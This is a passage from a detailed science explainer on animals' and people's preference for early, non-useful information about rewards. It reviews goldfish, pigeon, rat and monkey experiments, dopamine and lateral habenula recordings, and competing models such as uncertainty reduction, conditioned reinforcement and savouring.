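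The information signal seems to be related to value. Both the signal and the mice's preference were weaker when the wait was 1 second instead of 10, and the signal emerged as the mice learned that one port was informative. Recording alone can't show whether a mouse needs these neurons to choose the Info port.

### Goldfish that didn't care

The one clear exception so far is the goldfish. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025; preprint 2024), Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues tested eight goldfish in a tank with a screen at one end and a food dispenser on each side. A fish chose by swimming into the left or right zone. A coloured circle then appeared for 5 seconds, followed half the time by a food pellet. On the Info side, but not the NoInfo side, the colour showed whether a pellet was coming. Pellets were equally likely on both sides, so a fish lost no food by choosing Info.

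Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, but as a group they developed no preference. If anything, they liked the Info zone less, since they were slower to enter it when it was the only one available.

The fish had learned a good deal about the colours. They stayed near the dispenser when the colour meant a pellet was certain or possible, and swam away when it meant no food. In a later test, they chose directly between colours. They picked the "no food" colour only 17 per cent of the time against a colour that meant a 50 per cent chance of food. But they picked the "certain food" colour 46 per cent of the time against the same alternative, which shows no preference. Starlings given a similar choice do prefer the certain cue.

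That last result complicates the main conclusion of Ajuwon and colleagues. They reason that goldfish learn by association much as birds and mammals do, so if a preference for information were merely a by-product of such learning, goldfish should have it too. But the by-product account works only if the good cue is especially attractive. Suppose a goldfish values the "certain food" colour and the "half chance" colour equally, at *v*, and the "no food" colour at zero. The colours on the Info side are then worth *v*/2 on average, while the colour on the NoInfo side is worth *v*. A fish that chose sides by the appeal of their colours would avoid information, so its failure to seek information can't refute the by-product account for pigeons. The researchers acknowledge that the "certain food" colour may not have become strongly rewarding.

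The experiment could also have missed a weak preference. The researchers balanced the side of the Info option across the eight goldfish but never swapped it for any one fish, so a few strong habits of turning left or right could have hidden a weak preference for information. In the first mouse preprint, four of 33 mice seemed to prefer NoInfo until a swap of sides showed that they were just attached to one port. Still, experiments with two macaques, six starlings and eight rats have found strong preferences, and a preference that strong in goldfish would have been hard to miss.

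### Why might species differ?

It is tempting to rank the species by curiosity, but they did not do the same experiment.

| Species | Chance of reward, Info against NoInfo | Wait after the cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 20% against 50% | 10 s | Prefers Info |
| Starling | 5% against 50% | 10 s | Prefers Info |
| Rat | Equal | 10 s | Prefers Info |
| Mouse | 25% against 25% | 10 s | Prefers Info |
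| Goldfish | 50% against 50% | 5 s | No preference |

The difference in waiting time could matter a great deal. Longer waits strengthen the preference in several species, and mice lost the preference at delays not much shorter than the one used with the goldfish. Ajuwon and colleagues chose 5 seconds so that free-swimming fish would not lose interest in the task, and they point out that monkeys show a preference at that delay. But a 5-second wait may not affect a goldfish the way it affects a monkey, and nobody has reported testing the fish with a 10-second delay.

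Animals also develop a stronger preference when more of their training trials are forced, meaning that only one option is available, perhaps because they get to know both options better. Finding a suitable task can take a long time. Bussell told Thau that her group had struggled "for such a long time" to find a version for mice that they thought would work, while goldfish have been tested on only one version.

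Some cues may suit one species better than another. A pigeon can peck at a lit key while it waits, but a rat can't do much with a tone. Anselme and Blaisdell discuss this kind of difference in a 2024 comparison of pigeons and rats, whose title refers to "the problem of cue trackability". If animals are drawn to cues they can approach and touch, part of the gap between pigeons and rats may come from the experimental equipment.

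Birds may also be less sensitive to losing food than mammals are, and Ajuwon and colleagues see signs of this in their review. That would explain why pigeons and rats show similar preferences when choosing information doesn't reduce their food, but different ones when it does. It can't explain the goldfish result, because the goldfish stood to lose no food. The trend also rests on very few species, and the only birds among them are pigeons and starlings.

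Another proposal is that the "no food" cue puts rats off, while pigeons largely ignore it. The goldfish, which fled from the "no food" colour, would then resemble rats. But González and Blaisdell report that pigeons' preference for the poor but informative option grew along with their inhibition to the "no food" cue. Inhibition here means that the birds had learned to treat the cue as a signal that food would not come. If that were enough to spoil the informative option, those birds should have liked it less.

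The difference may also come from how goldfish feed. One foraging model explains the starlings' choices by the benefit of learning early that a chase is hopeless. Goldfish may rarely benefit in this way, because they belong to the carp family, whose members mostly suck up food and scavenge. Captive breeding could have reduced their interest in information, but laboratory rats and mice also come from captive stock, and they want the cue.

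### Inherited once or evolved several times?

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. They may both have inherited the preference from that ancestor, or each group may have evolved it separately. The goldfish result doesn't show which happened. The preference could have arisen after the ancestors of land vertebrates split from those of goldfish, or it could be older and goldfish could have lost it. Ajuwon and colleagues say that one species isn't enough to draw conclusions about the tens of thousands of other bony fish. Tests on frogs, turtles and lizards would help, because the frog lineage split off after the goldfish's but before birds and mammals diverged, and turtles and lizards are more closely related to birds than to mammals.

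No one has published a test on an invertebrate. The review proposes testing the common cuttlefish, which learns quickly, works hard for food and can forgo a meal now for a better one later. Its ancestors split from ours about 500 million years ago, and cephalopods probably evolved their sophisticated cognition independently, according to the review. The review argues that testing whether cuttlefish choose the Info option would show if the preference has evolved more than once.

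A preference for Info in cuttlefish might not by itself show that an interest in information evolved independently. Simple associative learning is widespread among animals, and if the preference is a by-product of such learning, cuttlefish could have it without having evolved any special interest in information. The same is true of vertebrates. Rats have preferred Info even without a clear good-news cue, while pigeons have shown little interest in bad news alone, so two species can make the same choice for different reasons. The evidence for independent evolution would be much stronger if cuttlefish wanted the cue more when the outcome was more uncertain, and wanted it even when the news was likely to be bad.

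## What do dopamine neurons and connected brain areas signal?

Two animals can choose the Info option for different reasons, so researchers have also studied brain activity when an animal finds out that information is coming. They began with dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain whose signals many neuroscientists believe the rest of the brain uses to learn which actions lead to reward. In 2009 Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from these neurons, one at a time, while their two macaques did the standard task.

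### One trial, three events

On a third of trials both targets appeared, on a third only the Info target, and on a third only the NoInfo target. The single-target trials matter because the monkeys hardly ever picked NoInfo when they had a choice. A typical dopamine neuron responded like this on the single-target trials:

| Event | Info trial | NoInfo trial |
|---|---|---|
| Target appears | Burst of firing | Dip in firing |
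| Cue appears | Burst if it means big, dip if it means small | Little response |
| Water arrives | Little response | Burst if big, dip if small |

The responses to the cue and the water match the reward prediction errors of a plain temporal-difference learner.

The response to the targets is surprising because the NoInfo target made the neurons fire less, even though it predicted just as much water as the Info target. A plain learner values both options at 0.5 (with the big reward as 1 and the small one as 0), so neither target should produce a prediction error. Suppose the monkey values the Info option at 0.5 + *b*, where *b* is the value it places on early information. One of the monkeys nearly always chose Info, so about two-thirds of its trials were informative, and its expectation just before the targets appeared would have been 0.5 + 2*b*/3. A lone Info target then gives an error of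 +*b*/3, and a lone NoInfo target gives −2*b*/3, which would explain the weaker firing.

When both targets appeared and the monkey chose Info, the neurons responded much as they did to the Info target alone. Neurons that distinguished the targets well on single-target trials also did so on choice trials. The correlation was 0.68 between two separate sets of data, so the effect is unlikely to be noise.

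### A small effect in selected neurons

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka used the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC area) to measure how well each neuron distinguished the targets. The ROC area is the probability that the neuron fired at a higher rate on a randomly chosen Info target trial than on a randomly chosen NoInfo target trial. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

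The average ROC area was about 0.6, so one neuron's response on a single trial would distinguish the targets only slightly better than chance. But the rest of the brain receives signals from many dopamine neurons at once. If the noise in 47 such neurons were independent and normally distributed, averaging their responses would raise the ROC area to about 0.96. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the true figure is probably lower.

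The researchers examined 108 neurons, and 84 of them had the slow, irregular firing and broad electrical spikes expected of dopamine cells. Forty-seven of those 84 were also recorded over enough trials and fired more for signs of a big reward than for signs of a small one. Twenty of the 47 came from one monkey and 27 from the other.

The study selected neurons by their responses to the cues and the water, not to the targets, so the selection can't have created the preference for the Info target. The study shows that neurons that signal water also tend to signal information, but it doesn't show what share of all dopamine neurons do so, because the selection excluded any that responded to information but not to water.

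The neurons may have tracked how much the monkey wanted information, not only whether information was coming. The monkey that chose Info more often also had the stronger neural preference, but a comparison of two animals is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from the other monkey, whose choices varied from day to day. Neurons recorded on days when it chose Info more often distinguished the targets better (rank correlation *rho* = 0.44). The animals' preference for information was not reliably related to how strongly the neurons responded to water or to the cues, which makes a general increase in neural responses on those days a less likely explanation.

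A correlation of 0.44 from 27 neurons in one animal is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers also recorded the neurons' activity without changing it, so we can't tell from the recordings whether these neurons caused the monkeys to prefer information.

### Neurons that fire when things get worse

Part of the dopamine signal comes from the lateral habenula, a small structure found in even the most primitive living vertebrates. Its neurons respond in roughly the opposite way to dopamine neurons, firing more when things turn out worse than expected and less when they turn out better. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*, found that these neurons responded most to the cue for the worst event in each setting. That was the cue for no reward when monkeys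 could get rewards, and the cue for punishment when they faced punishment.

Most habenula neurons release glutamate, which excites the cells it reaches, so they inhibit dopamine neurons indirectly. They excite the rostromedial tegmental nucleus, a nearby group of inhibitory cells, which then quietens the dopamine neurons (Hong, Jhou and colleagues, 2011, *Negative Reward Signals from the Lateral Habenula to Dopamine Neurons Are Mediated*).

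Dopamine neurons also get information about reward from sources other than the habenula. *Habenula lesions reveal that multiple mechanisms underlie dopamine prediction errors* (Tian and Uchida, 2015) reports that damaging the habenula and its surroundings in mice impaired only some parts of the dopamine error signal.

If the brain treats information as a reward, there should be prediction errors for information too. The 2009 task could test this only when the targets appeared, because after that the monkey knew whether an informative cue was coming. In a 2011 follow-up, the same two researchers recorded from the habenula and used options that offered different chances of an informative cue, as described in *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020). A monkey could now expect information and not get it, or get it unexpectedly.

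Some habenula neurons fired more when the monkey got less information than predicted, as they did when it got less juice than predicted. Their activity ranked the options by how informative they were, even when the monkey's choices did so less reliably. This makes it less likely that the neurons merely reflect a decision already made.

### One number for information and juice

A neuron could respond to both water and information without adding their values together. The relative sizes of its two responses might be unrelated to how much the animal values each. Testing this requires offers that vary in many ways at once, as they did in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*. Two of the monkeys in that study chose between offers while the team recorded from 375 neurons in the habenula and 294 in the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia (structures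 deep in the brain that help select actions) that sends signals to the habenula.

The team again modelled an offer's total subjective value as a weighted sum of its features, fitted to each monkey's choices, this time with ten features that included timing. They then tried to predict each neuron's firing in two ways, once from the total value alone and once from all ten features with whatever weights suited that neuron best. The comparison gives an index:

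$$\text{Value coding index} = \frac{\text{variance explained by total value alone}}{\text{variance explained by all the features}}$$

Both quantities are amounts above chance. The index is 1 if the neuron's response to an offer depends only on what the whole offer is worth to the monkey, and 0 if the neuron responds to the offer's features in a pattern unrelated to that worth.

Among neurons that responded strongly to the offers, most in the habenula had a high index, many close to 1, while indexes in the pallidum were spread fairly evenly from low to high. One pallidum neuron fired for information, and more so when the cue would come long before the outcome or resolve a lot of uncertainty, but it did not respond to the amount of juice. Another responded to the size and timing of the juice but not to information, so it would have looked like a perfect value neuron if the experimenters had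 varied only the juice.

The average activity of all the recorded habenula neurons also fell steadily as the value of an offer rose, so selecting strongly responding neurons doesn't explain the habenula result. Habenula activity also helped predict choices even after accounting for the offers themselves. When a neuron responded to an offer as it usually did to a worse one, the monkey was less likely to pick that offer on that trial. The link was stronger for the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two.

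The team then stimulated the habenula directly, passing a weak electric current of 50 microamperes through it for half a second while the monkey looked at one of the offers. Extra habenula firing should make an offer seem worse, and both monkeys chose the second offer less often when the current came during it. The effect was the same as removing 0.164 millilitres of juice from the offer for animal R and 0.036 for the other monkey. Animal R had been willing to give up 0.048 millilitres for information, so the current changed the offer's value by more than three times as much as information did.

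Current during the first offer had no measurable effect. The researchers had expected a weaker effect then, because a monkey has time to look at the first offer again before deciding. Checks ruled out the possibility that the current simply made the eyes move. But it may have excited nerve fibres that only pass through the habenula, although the team chose settings meant to limit this. Earlier work found that habenula responses come too late to guide very quick, simple choices, so the habenula may matter only when a choice takes some thought.

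The stimulation shows that activity in or around the habenula can change the value of an offer during a decision. This doesn't establish that the habenula makes information valuable, because the current had the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the value of the whole offer, including the juice.

### Neurons that keep information and water apart

Blanchard and colleagues found a different pattern in the orbitofrontal cortex. They recorded from one part of it, area 13, while monkeys gave up water for early news about their gambles. The monkeys combined the value of water and the value of information when they chose, but the neurons did not systematically combine them. The researchers call the two codes orthogonal, meaning that a neuron's response to more water does not predict its response to information. In an article for a general audience, Hemmelder and Blanchard give the example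 of a neuron that fires more for a drink and less for information, or the other way round. Bussell and colleagues found a similar separation in mice.

Orbitofrontal neurons may encode every feature of an offer separately, not just information. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave monkeys options with several features, each shown by its own cue, and tracked which cue they were looking at. The neurons encoded the value of the feature the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other features. The experiment did not test early information, but it suggests that separate encoding of information and water is not evidence of a special system for curiosity.

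There is a good reason for some part of the brain to track information and reward separately. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov point out that in a restaurant we are glad to get either the menu or the meal, but we know which one we are expecting and would notice if the wrong one came. An animal that stored only a total value could not tell a missing cue from a missing drink, so it would not know which to look for.

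These findings fit together if the brain first processes information and reward separately, partly combines them in areas such as the pallidum, and combines them into a total by the time signals reach the habenula. This order is a plausible reconstruction from separate experiments. No one has recorded from all of these areas in the same animals doing the same task.

### Waiting for the answer

Dopamine and habenula neurons respond briefly when expectations change, so some other signal must keep an animal interested between learning that information is available and getting it. White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019), in *A neural network for information seeking*, looked for such a signal in three connected areas of the monkey brain: the anterior cingulate cortex (near the front of the brain), part of the striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia), and the pallidum.

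They first showed monkeys pictures that meant a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of juice. All three areas contained neurons whose activity changed most when the outcome was uncertain and least for the 0 and 100 per cent pictures. The change grew as the outcome approached. Some neurons became more active and others, mainly in the pallidum, became less active. The 100 per cent picture had a weaker effect than the 50 per cent picture, so these neurons weren't signalling how much juice to expect.

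The neurons might have been anticipating either the uncertain juice or information about the outcome. To distinguish these possibilities, White and colleagues gave the information before the juice on some trials. Each picture appeared three seconds before the outcome. One second after an Info picture, a coloured cue revealed what the outcome would be, while after a NoInfo picture the cue's colour was uninformative. If a neuron anticipates uncertain juice, its activity should be the same during the first second after either kind of picture. If it anticipates information, its activity should build up before the cue on Info trials and before the juice on NoInfo trials.

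Of the 154 uncertainty-related neurons in this test, 65 changed their activity before an informative cue (Info trials) in a way they did not before a meaningless one (NoInfo trials). Those whose activity built up before the cue on Info trials also tended to show a build-up before the outcome on NoInfo trials, even though the answer was a colour in the first case and juice or its absence in the second.

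The monkeys' gaze followed a similar pattern. Just before an informative cue was due, the monkeys looked more at the picture that meant a 50 per cent chance of juice than at the one that guaranteed it. They barely licked at that point, so they were probably not expecting juice right then. The neurons' activity started to change well before the monkeys' eyes moved towards or away from the picture, first in the cingulate cortex.

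In the last experiment, a monkey had to look at the picture to make the cue appear, but the outcome came at the same time whatever the monkey did. Monkeys looked faster at Info pictures. White and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the striatum or pallidum on one side of the brain. Over 17 sessions, this reduced the monkeys' speed advantage for Info pictures on the side of the screen opposite the injection. The advantage did not change in 26 control sessions with salt water or a sham injection.

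General drowsiness can't easily explain this, because silencing the striatum slowed looks at Info pictures but had no clear effect on looks at NoInfo pictures, and silencing the pallidum made looks at NoInfo pictures faster. This is better causal evidence about information itself than the habenula stimulation, because silencing changed the monkeys' responses to pictures that differed only in what they would reveal. But the evidence concerns how quickly monkeys look, and White and colleagues didn't test whether a monkey with a silenced striatum would also give up less juice for the cue.

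### Brain signals in people

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in people, so the human evidence comes from methods that measure the combined activity of many cells. In a 2018 electroencephalography (EEG) study, Brydevall and colleagues measured voltages on the scalp while people received news about money. Their task separated surprise about how much money people got from surprise about how much information they got, which usually occur together. According to Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, the two kinds of surprise produced very similar signals, with much the same timing and scalp position.

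The signal, called the feedback-related negativity, is a dip in voltage shortly after someone learns how they did. It comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate. The resemblance supports the idea that people process errors about information much as they process errors about money. It can't show that the same neurons process both kinds of error, because two intermingled groups of cells would look the same in scalp recordings.

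Brain scans of people show a similar pattern. The review by Bromberg-Martin and Monosov describes a 2018 study by Charpentier and colleagues, which found that the parts of the human midbrain containing dopamine neurons responded to unexpected information. The response was stronger when the information was about likely gains than when it was about likely losses. In a study by Kobayashi and Hsu, people could buy partial information about a lottery before deciding whether to play. Activity in several brain areas, including the lower part of the striatum, reflected the value of the information as well as the value of money. The information was partly useful in that task, so the study doesn't show how the brain values information that people cannot use at all.

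Other scans suggest more separation between reward and information. In 2022, Cogliati Dezza and colleagues reported that one region of the human prefrontal cortex followed the value of reward and another followed the value of information. These values are easily confused in experiments on exploration. People keep choosing the option that gives high rewards, so they tend to know least about the options that seem to give less. A brain area that responds to low reward can therefore look as if it responds to information. The two regions still differed after the analysis separated the two values. But what people learned in this task could help them choose later, so the result may not apply to information they cannot use.

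In 2020, Vellani and colleagues tested whether dopamine affects what people want to know by giving some participants L-DOPA, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, and others a placebo. People who took the placebo asked for more information about possible gains than about possible losses, but this difference disappeared in people who took L-DOPA.

L-DOPA changed how much people's information seeking depended on whether the news was likely to be good. It did not make them seek more information of every kind, as we would expect if dopamine simply made information attractive. This is evidence that dopamine plays some part in human information seeking, but L-DOPA raises dopamine levels in much of the brain for hours, which is very different from a burst lasting a fraction of a second when a target appears.

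### Why the recordings don't reveal the motive

A dopamine neuron that fires for the Info target shows that the monkey's brain values the Info option more, which was already fairly clear from its choices. It doesn't show where the extra value comes from. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their study leaves this open.

Suppose one monkey values knowledge itself, so it gets a bonus of *b* from any informative cue, good or bad. A second monkey doesn't care about knowledge but especially enjoys good news, so it values the good cue at 1 + 2*b* instead of 1, and the bad cue at 0. Because the two cues are equally likely, the Info option is worth 0.5 + *b* to both monkeys. Their dopamine neurons should therefore respond to the targets in the same way, as should any habenula neurons that signal total value. A current that subtracts a fixed amount from that total would also affect both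 monkeys in the same way.

The neurons that White and colleagues found seem more helpful, since they responded most when the chance of juice was 50 per cent and the outcome was most uncertain. But the average good surprise is also largest at 50 per cent. If the chance of juice is *p*, a good cue comes with probability *p* and raises the expectation by 1 − *p*, so the average good surprise is *p*(1 − *p*). A monkey that looked forward to pleasant surprises could therefore show the same pattern as one that wanted its uncertainty resolved.

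The two monkeys should have different prediction errors when the cue appears. The first expects 0.5 + *b* and gets its bonus with either cue, so its errors are +0.5 and −0.5. The second also expects 0.5 + *b*, but the good cue is worth 1 + 2*b* to it and the bad cue is worth nothing, so its errors are +(0.5 + *b*) and −(0.5 + *b*). In principle, one could compare these errors with the errors of 0.5 that the water itself produces on NoInfo trials, but this would be hard in practice because a shape on a screen and water in the mouth may affect the neurons differently regardless of their value. Dopamine neurons also fire fewer than about ten times a second at rest, so their firing can't fall much further to reflect a larger negative error.

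## Do choosers want knowledge or good news?

A monkey would choose the Info option whether it wanted knowledge or good news, and recordings of dopamine and habenula neurons don't distinguish the two motives. Researchers can distinguish them by taking away the good cue, offering news of punishments instead of rewards, or leaving the animal with nothing to find out. How to interpret the results depends on what each of three explanations predicts.

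### Ending the doubt

The most direct explanation is that reducing uncertainty is rewarding in itself. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov write that we often seek useless information "as if the information is a source of value in its own right". Waiting in doubt may be unpleasant, so that news brings relief, or learning something may be pleasant even if the doubt before it wasn't unpleasant. The 2024 review by Ajuwon and colleagues suggests that both may be true.

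Suppose a reward counts as 1 and arrives with probability *p*. An animal that dislikes doubt might value the wait for it at

$$v(p) = p - k\,p(1-p)$$

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the reward, and *k* measures how much the animal dislikes this variance. An informative cue moves *p* to 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and the Info option is worth *k* *p*(1 − *p*) more than the NoInfo option. This advantage is largest when *p* = 1/2 and zero when the animal already knows the outcome.

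Uncertainty reduction is a simple explanation for why monkeys and people give up more for a cue when the reward is less certain. It also predicts that they should welcome bad news as much as good news, because either one ends the doubt.

### A good cue that outweighs the bad one

Conditioned reinforcement only requires the good cue to encourage a choice more than the bad cue discourages it. The animal doesn't have to be sensitive to anything as abstract as uncertainty. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* points out that standard learning theory assumes animals learn more from an outcome than from its absence, which is a reason to expect the good cue to have the larger effect.

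To explain the choices in some experiments, the good cue would have to be very attractive. A pigeon that prefers a 20 per cent chance of food with cues to a 50 per cent chance without them must get the equivalent of at least 0.3 of a portion per choice from the cues. The good cue appears on only one choice in five, so each appearance must be worth at least 1.5 portions, on top of the food that follows. Ajuwon and colleagues object in their goldfish paper that a cue that owes its appeal to food would then have to be much more rewarding than the food itself.

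In one reply, Smith and Zentall argued in 2016 that pigeons choose mainly by how much food an option's best cue predicts, not by how much food the option yields overall. On this view, pigeons prefer an option with a cue that guarantees food to one with a cue that signals a half chance, however rarely the first cue appears.

Beierholm and Dayan (2010), in *Pavlovian-Instrumental Interaction in ‘Observing Behavior’*, found a way to produce the preference without an especially attractive good cue. They started with a plain temporal-difference learner and added one assumption. To connect a cue with water that comes seconds later, an animal has to stay engaged and keep the cue in working memory. In their model, the animal sometimes disengages, and it does so more often when it expects less. The effect depends on the cue:

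1. After the good cue, the animal expects a lot, stays engaged and learns the cue's full value.
2. After the bad cue, it often disengages, but this hardly matters because the cue was worth almost nothing anyway.
3. After an uninformative cue, it expects a middling reward and disengages now and then. On those trials it learns as if the cue led to little or nothing, so it undervalues the cue.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 at even odds, and the animal disengages one time in ten after seeing the uninformative cue. It learns to value that cue at about 0.45, while the values of the good and bad cues still average 0.5. It therefore prefers the Info option, even though it has no interest in information and doesn't overrate good news.

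Simulations of this model reproduced the choices of the two monkeys in the 2009 experiment and the response of their dopamine neurons to the targets. Beierholm and Dayan also noted that the monkeys learned slowly, taking 1,200 to 2,400 choices to acquire or reverse the preference, which suggested to them that information was worth very little to the animals. That was a fair reading when the monkeys gave up no juice for the cue. It is less convincing now that a monkey in the 2024 study has given up about 16 per cent of its expected juice, because Beierholm and Dayan expected disengagement to have only a modest effect on choices.

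The model also predicts that dopamine responses to big drinks on NoInfo trials will fall into two clusters. If an animal has disengaged when a big drink arrives, the prediction error should be roughly twice as large as when it is still expecting half. But dopamine neurons fire so slowly that these clusters would be hard to see.

### Enjoying the wait

Economists have focused on the time before the reward. In Kreps and Porteus's 1978 theory, people can care about when uncertainty is resolved, but the theory doesn't specify a feeling behind that preference. In 2001 Caplin and Leahy extended expected utility theory to include feelings of anticipation. In their theory, someone who has good news can enjoy looking forward to the reward (savouring), while someone who has bad news may feel dread.

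Savouring alone doesn't produce a preference for early news. Suppose a person who is certain of a reward gets *A* units of pleasure from waiting for it, and a person with a 50% chance gets *A*/2. The Info option gives *A* half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages *A*/2.

Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, proposed that surprise makes the anticipation stronger. In their model, the value of a cue is

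$$Q = \eta\,V_{\text{anticipation}} + V_{\text{reward}}, \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + c\,|\delta|$$

Here *δ* is the reward prediction error when the cue appears, *η*₀ is the ordinary weight of anticipation and *c* is the strength of the boost. At even odds, the good cue raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1, so *δ* is 0.5 and the wait is worth (*η*₀ + 0.5*c*)*A*. The good cue appears on half of the Info trials. The uninformative cue produces no prediction error, so the wait after it is worth *η*₀*A*/2. The Info option is therefore worth *cA*/4 more on average.

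The length of the wait matters because it determines how much there is to enjoy. In the model, anticipation grows at rate *ν* as the reward approaches, and the person discounts later pleasures at rate *γ*. Adding up the discounted anticipation of a reward *R* over a wait of length *T* gives

$$V_{\text{anticipation}} = R\,\frac{e^{-\gamma T}-e^{-\nu T}}{\nu-\gamma}$$

This is zero when there is no wait, rises to a peak as the wait gets longer, and then falls because of discounting. People should therefore care little about early news before a short wait and more before a longer one.

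Iigaya and colleagues tested this on 14 heterosexual men, using erotic pictures as rewards because people can't spend money in the middle of an experiment. A picture appeared half the time, whatever the men chose. On average they were indifferent to early news when the wait was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but preferred it at 20 or 40. In a second experiment, 31 other men faced the different waits in random order. They showed no preference for early news at waits of up to 10 seconds, but clearly preferred it at 20 and 40.

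To the researchers' surprise, the model fitted best when the absence of a picture had a negative value (−0.84) almost as large as the positive value of a picture (0.85). In that case, surprising news increases dread as well as savouring, and people should want it only if the savouring outweighs the dread. According to the fitted rates, dread is concentrated in the last few seconds before the outcome, while savouring builds over a longer time. With those rates, the formula gives about one and a half times as much savouring as dread for a 2.5-second wait, and about five times as much for a 20-second wait.

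The model also predicts that the preference will disappear again at extremely long waits, which the researchers estimate at more than 135 seconds. No one in these experiments waited long enough to test that.

### One curve for all three explanations

Conditioned reinforcement and savouring can both rest on the same mathematical property. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after the cue the chooser values the reward she expects at its square. If she learns the outcome early, she expects either 1 or 0, and the squares average 0.5. If she learns it late, she expects 0.5 throughout the wait, which she values at only 0.25, so she prefers to know early.

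Squaring has this effect because it is convex. Its graph bends upwards, so the average height of two points on it is greater than the curve's height midway between them. In conditioned reinforcement, the curve's height represents how attractive a cue is, and a cue for guaranteed food is more than twice as attractive as a cue for a half chance of food. In savouring, it represents the pleasure of waiting. Kreps and Porteus's theory allows the curve to bend either way. Someone who takes square roots instead of squares gets 0.5 from early news and about 0.71 from late news, so they would rather not know early.

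Skyrms's graph for an ideal chooser is also convex, but only because new information can change which action is best. When the chooser has no actions left to choose between, the convexity has to come from how the chooser feels or learns.

A dislike of uncertainty gives the same curve. If *k* is 1, the formula for uncertainty reduction becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². An animal that dislikes variance and one whose pleasure grows with the square of the probability of reward would therefore make identical choices whenever there is only one size of reward. In the simple version of boosted savouring, where not getting the reward has a value of zero, the advantage of the Info option is *c* *p*(1 − *p*)*A*, which also peaks at even odds. So a preference for information that is strongest at even odds is poor evidence for any one explanation over the others.

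Beierholm and Dayan similarly say that the non-linearity is what needs explaining, rather than the mere fact that animals like the good cue or look forward to the reward. They call it a concavity, though most mathematicians would call this shape convex. They attribute it to the uninformative cue being valued too little, whereas some other accounts attribute it to the good cue being valued too much.

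### When certain food loses to a half chance

A 1990 experiment by Spetch and colleagues challenges the idea that animals want relief from uncertainty. Pigeons chose between an option that always led to food and one that led to food half the time, with a cue that revealed the outcome in advance. As the wait for food grew longer, the pigeons increasingly chose the second option. The first option gave twice as much food on average and involved no uncertainty, so a bird that simply disliked uncertainty would have chosen it every time.

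The pleasure of learning the outcome could explain why a pigeon chooses the gamble only if the result of one coin toss were worth at least half a portion of food to it, which is a lot for a hungry bird to give up out of curiosity.

Simple conditioned reinforcement doesn't explain the choice either, because both options can produce a cue that reliably means food, and the certain option produces it twice as often. The explanation works better if a good cue gains appeal by contrast with a lower expectation, as several researchers on pigeons have proposed. Boosted savouring involves much the same contrast, since only the good cue after the gamble comes as a surprise. It also fits the behaviour of some of the birds, which pecked enthusiastically while waiting after the gamble's good cue but were fairly quiet while waiting for food that had been certain all along. Iigaya and colleagues took the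 idea of boosting from this observation, so the observation doesn't independently confirm it. They also note that individual birds differed a great deal.

### Can bad news do the job alone?

If animals want to reduce uncertainty, a signal that appears only when no food is coming should be enough for them, because its absence means that food is coming. If they want to see the cue that signals food, removing that cue should eliminate their preference for the informative option.

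*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reports a test of this with 24 rats. Both levers, Info and NoInfo, led to food half the time, 10 seconds after a press. The NoInfo lever always produced an uninformative sound. On the Info lever, eight rats heard one sound before food and another when no food was coming. Eight others heard a sound only when no food was coming, and the remaining eight heard one only before food.

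| Sounds on the Info lever | Final preference for Info |
|---|---|
| Good and bad | 99.8% |
| Bad only | 90% |
| Good only | 98.8% |

The 90 per cent figure may be compatible with conditioned reinforcement, even though the only sound those rats could get by choosing Info was bad news. The silence may have become a good cue for them. Silence after pressing the Info lever meant that food was coming, and the rats had learned this. They spent 1.76 seconds with their heads in the food tray during the silence and 0.70 seconds during the bad sound.

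The rats' learning speeds suggest that reducing uncertainty was not their only motive. Rats that heard a sound only when no food was coming had exactly as much information as rats that heard one only when food was coming, but they took longer to develop the preference. Conditioned reinforcement can explain the delay, because animals find it harder to link food with a missing signal than with one that is present.

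When only the Info lever was available, all three groups of rats pressed it about equally quickly. When only the NoInfo lever was available, the groups differed in how long they took to press it, although it worked the same way for all of them. This might mean that the rats were put off by the NoInfo option more than they were drawn to the Info option, which would fit either a dislike of uncertainty or a tendency to undervalue the uninformative cue. However, pigeons in a quite different task also changed mainly in how quickly they responded to the worse option, so the pattern may be a general feature of choice.

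Pigeons respond to bad news differently. In several experiments since the 1970s, a signal for no food was not enough to keep them making observing responses. This is some of the strongest evidence against the uncertainty-reduction explanation, at least in pigeons. It also makes the rat result harder to explain away, because if silence can become a good cue for rats, we would expect the same in pigeons.

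The same paper cites experiments in which starlings, monkeys and people, like the rats, wanted information even without an obvious good cue. Lieberman and colleagues summed up their 1997 result in people with the subtitle "bad news is sometimes better than no news". Beierholm and Dayan find the human evidence confusing overall, perhaps because people often expect some control over the outcome.

### Looking for a cue with nothing to add

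In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016), Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb let two monkeys search for information about a possible reward without making them choose between options. Each trial began with a cue that meant a 0, 50 or 100 per cent chance of juice. Three white shapes then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that revealed the outcome. A monkey could uncover a shape by looking at it for 300 milliseconds, or it could do nothing. Whatever the monkey did, the outcome came 3.3 seconds after the search began.

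| First cue | Search if the monkey wants to reduce uncertainty | Search if it wants to see a good cue | What the monkeys did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Least | Searched little |
| 50% | Most | Intermediate | Searched most |
| 100% | None | Most | Searched a lot |

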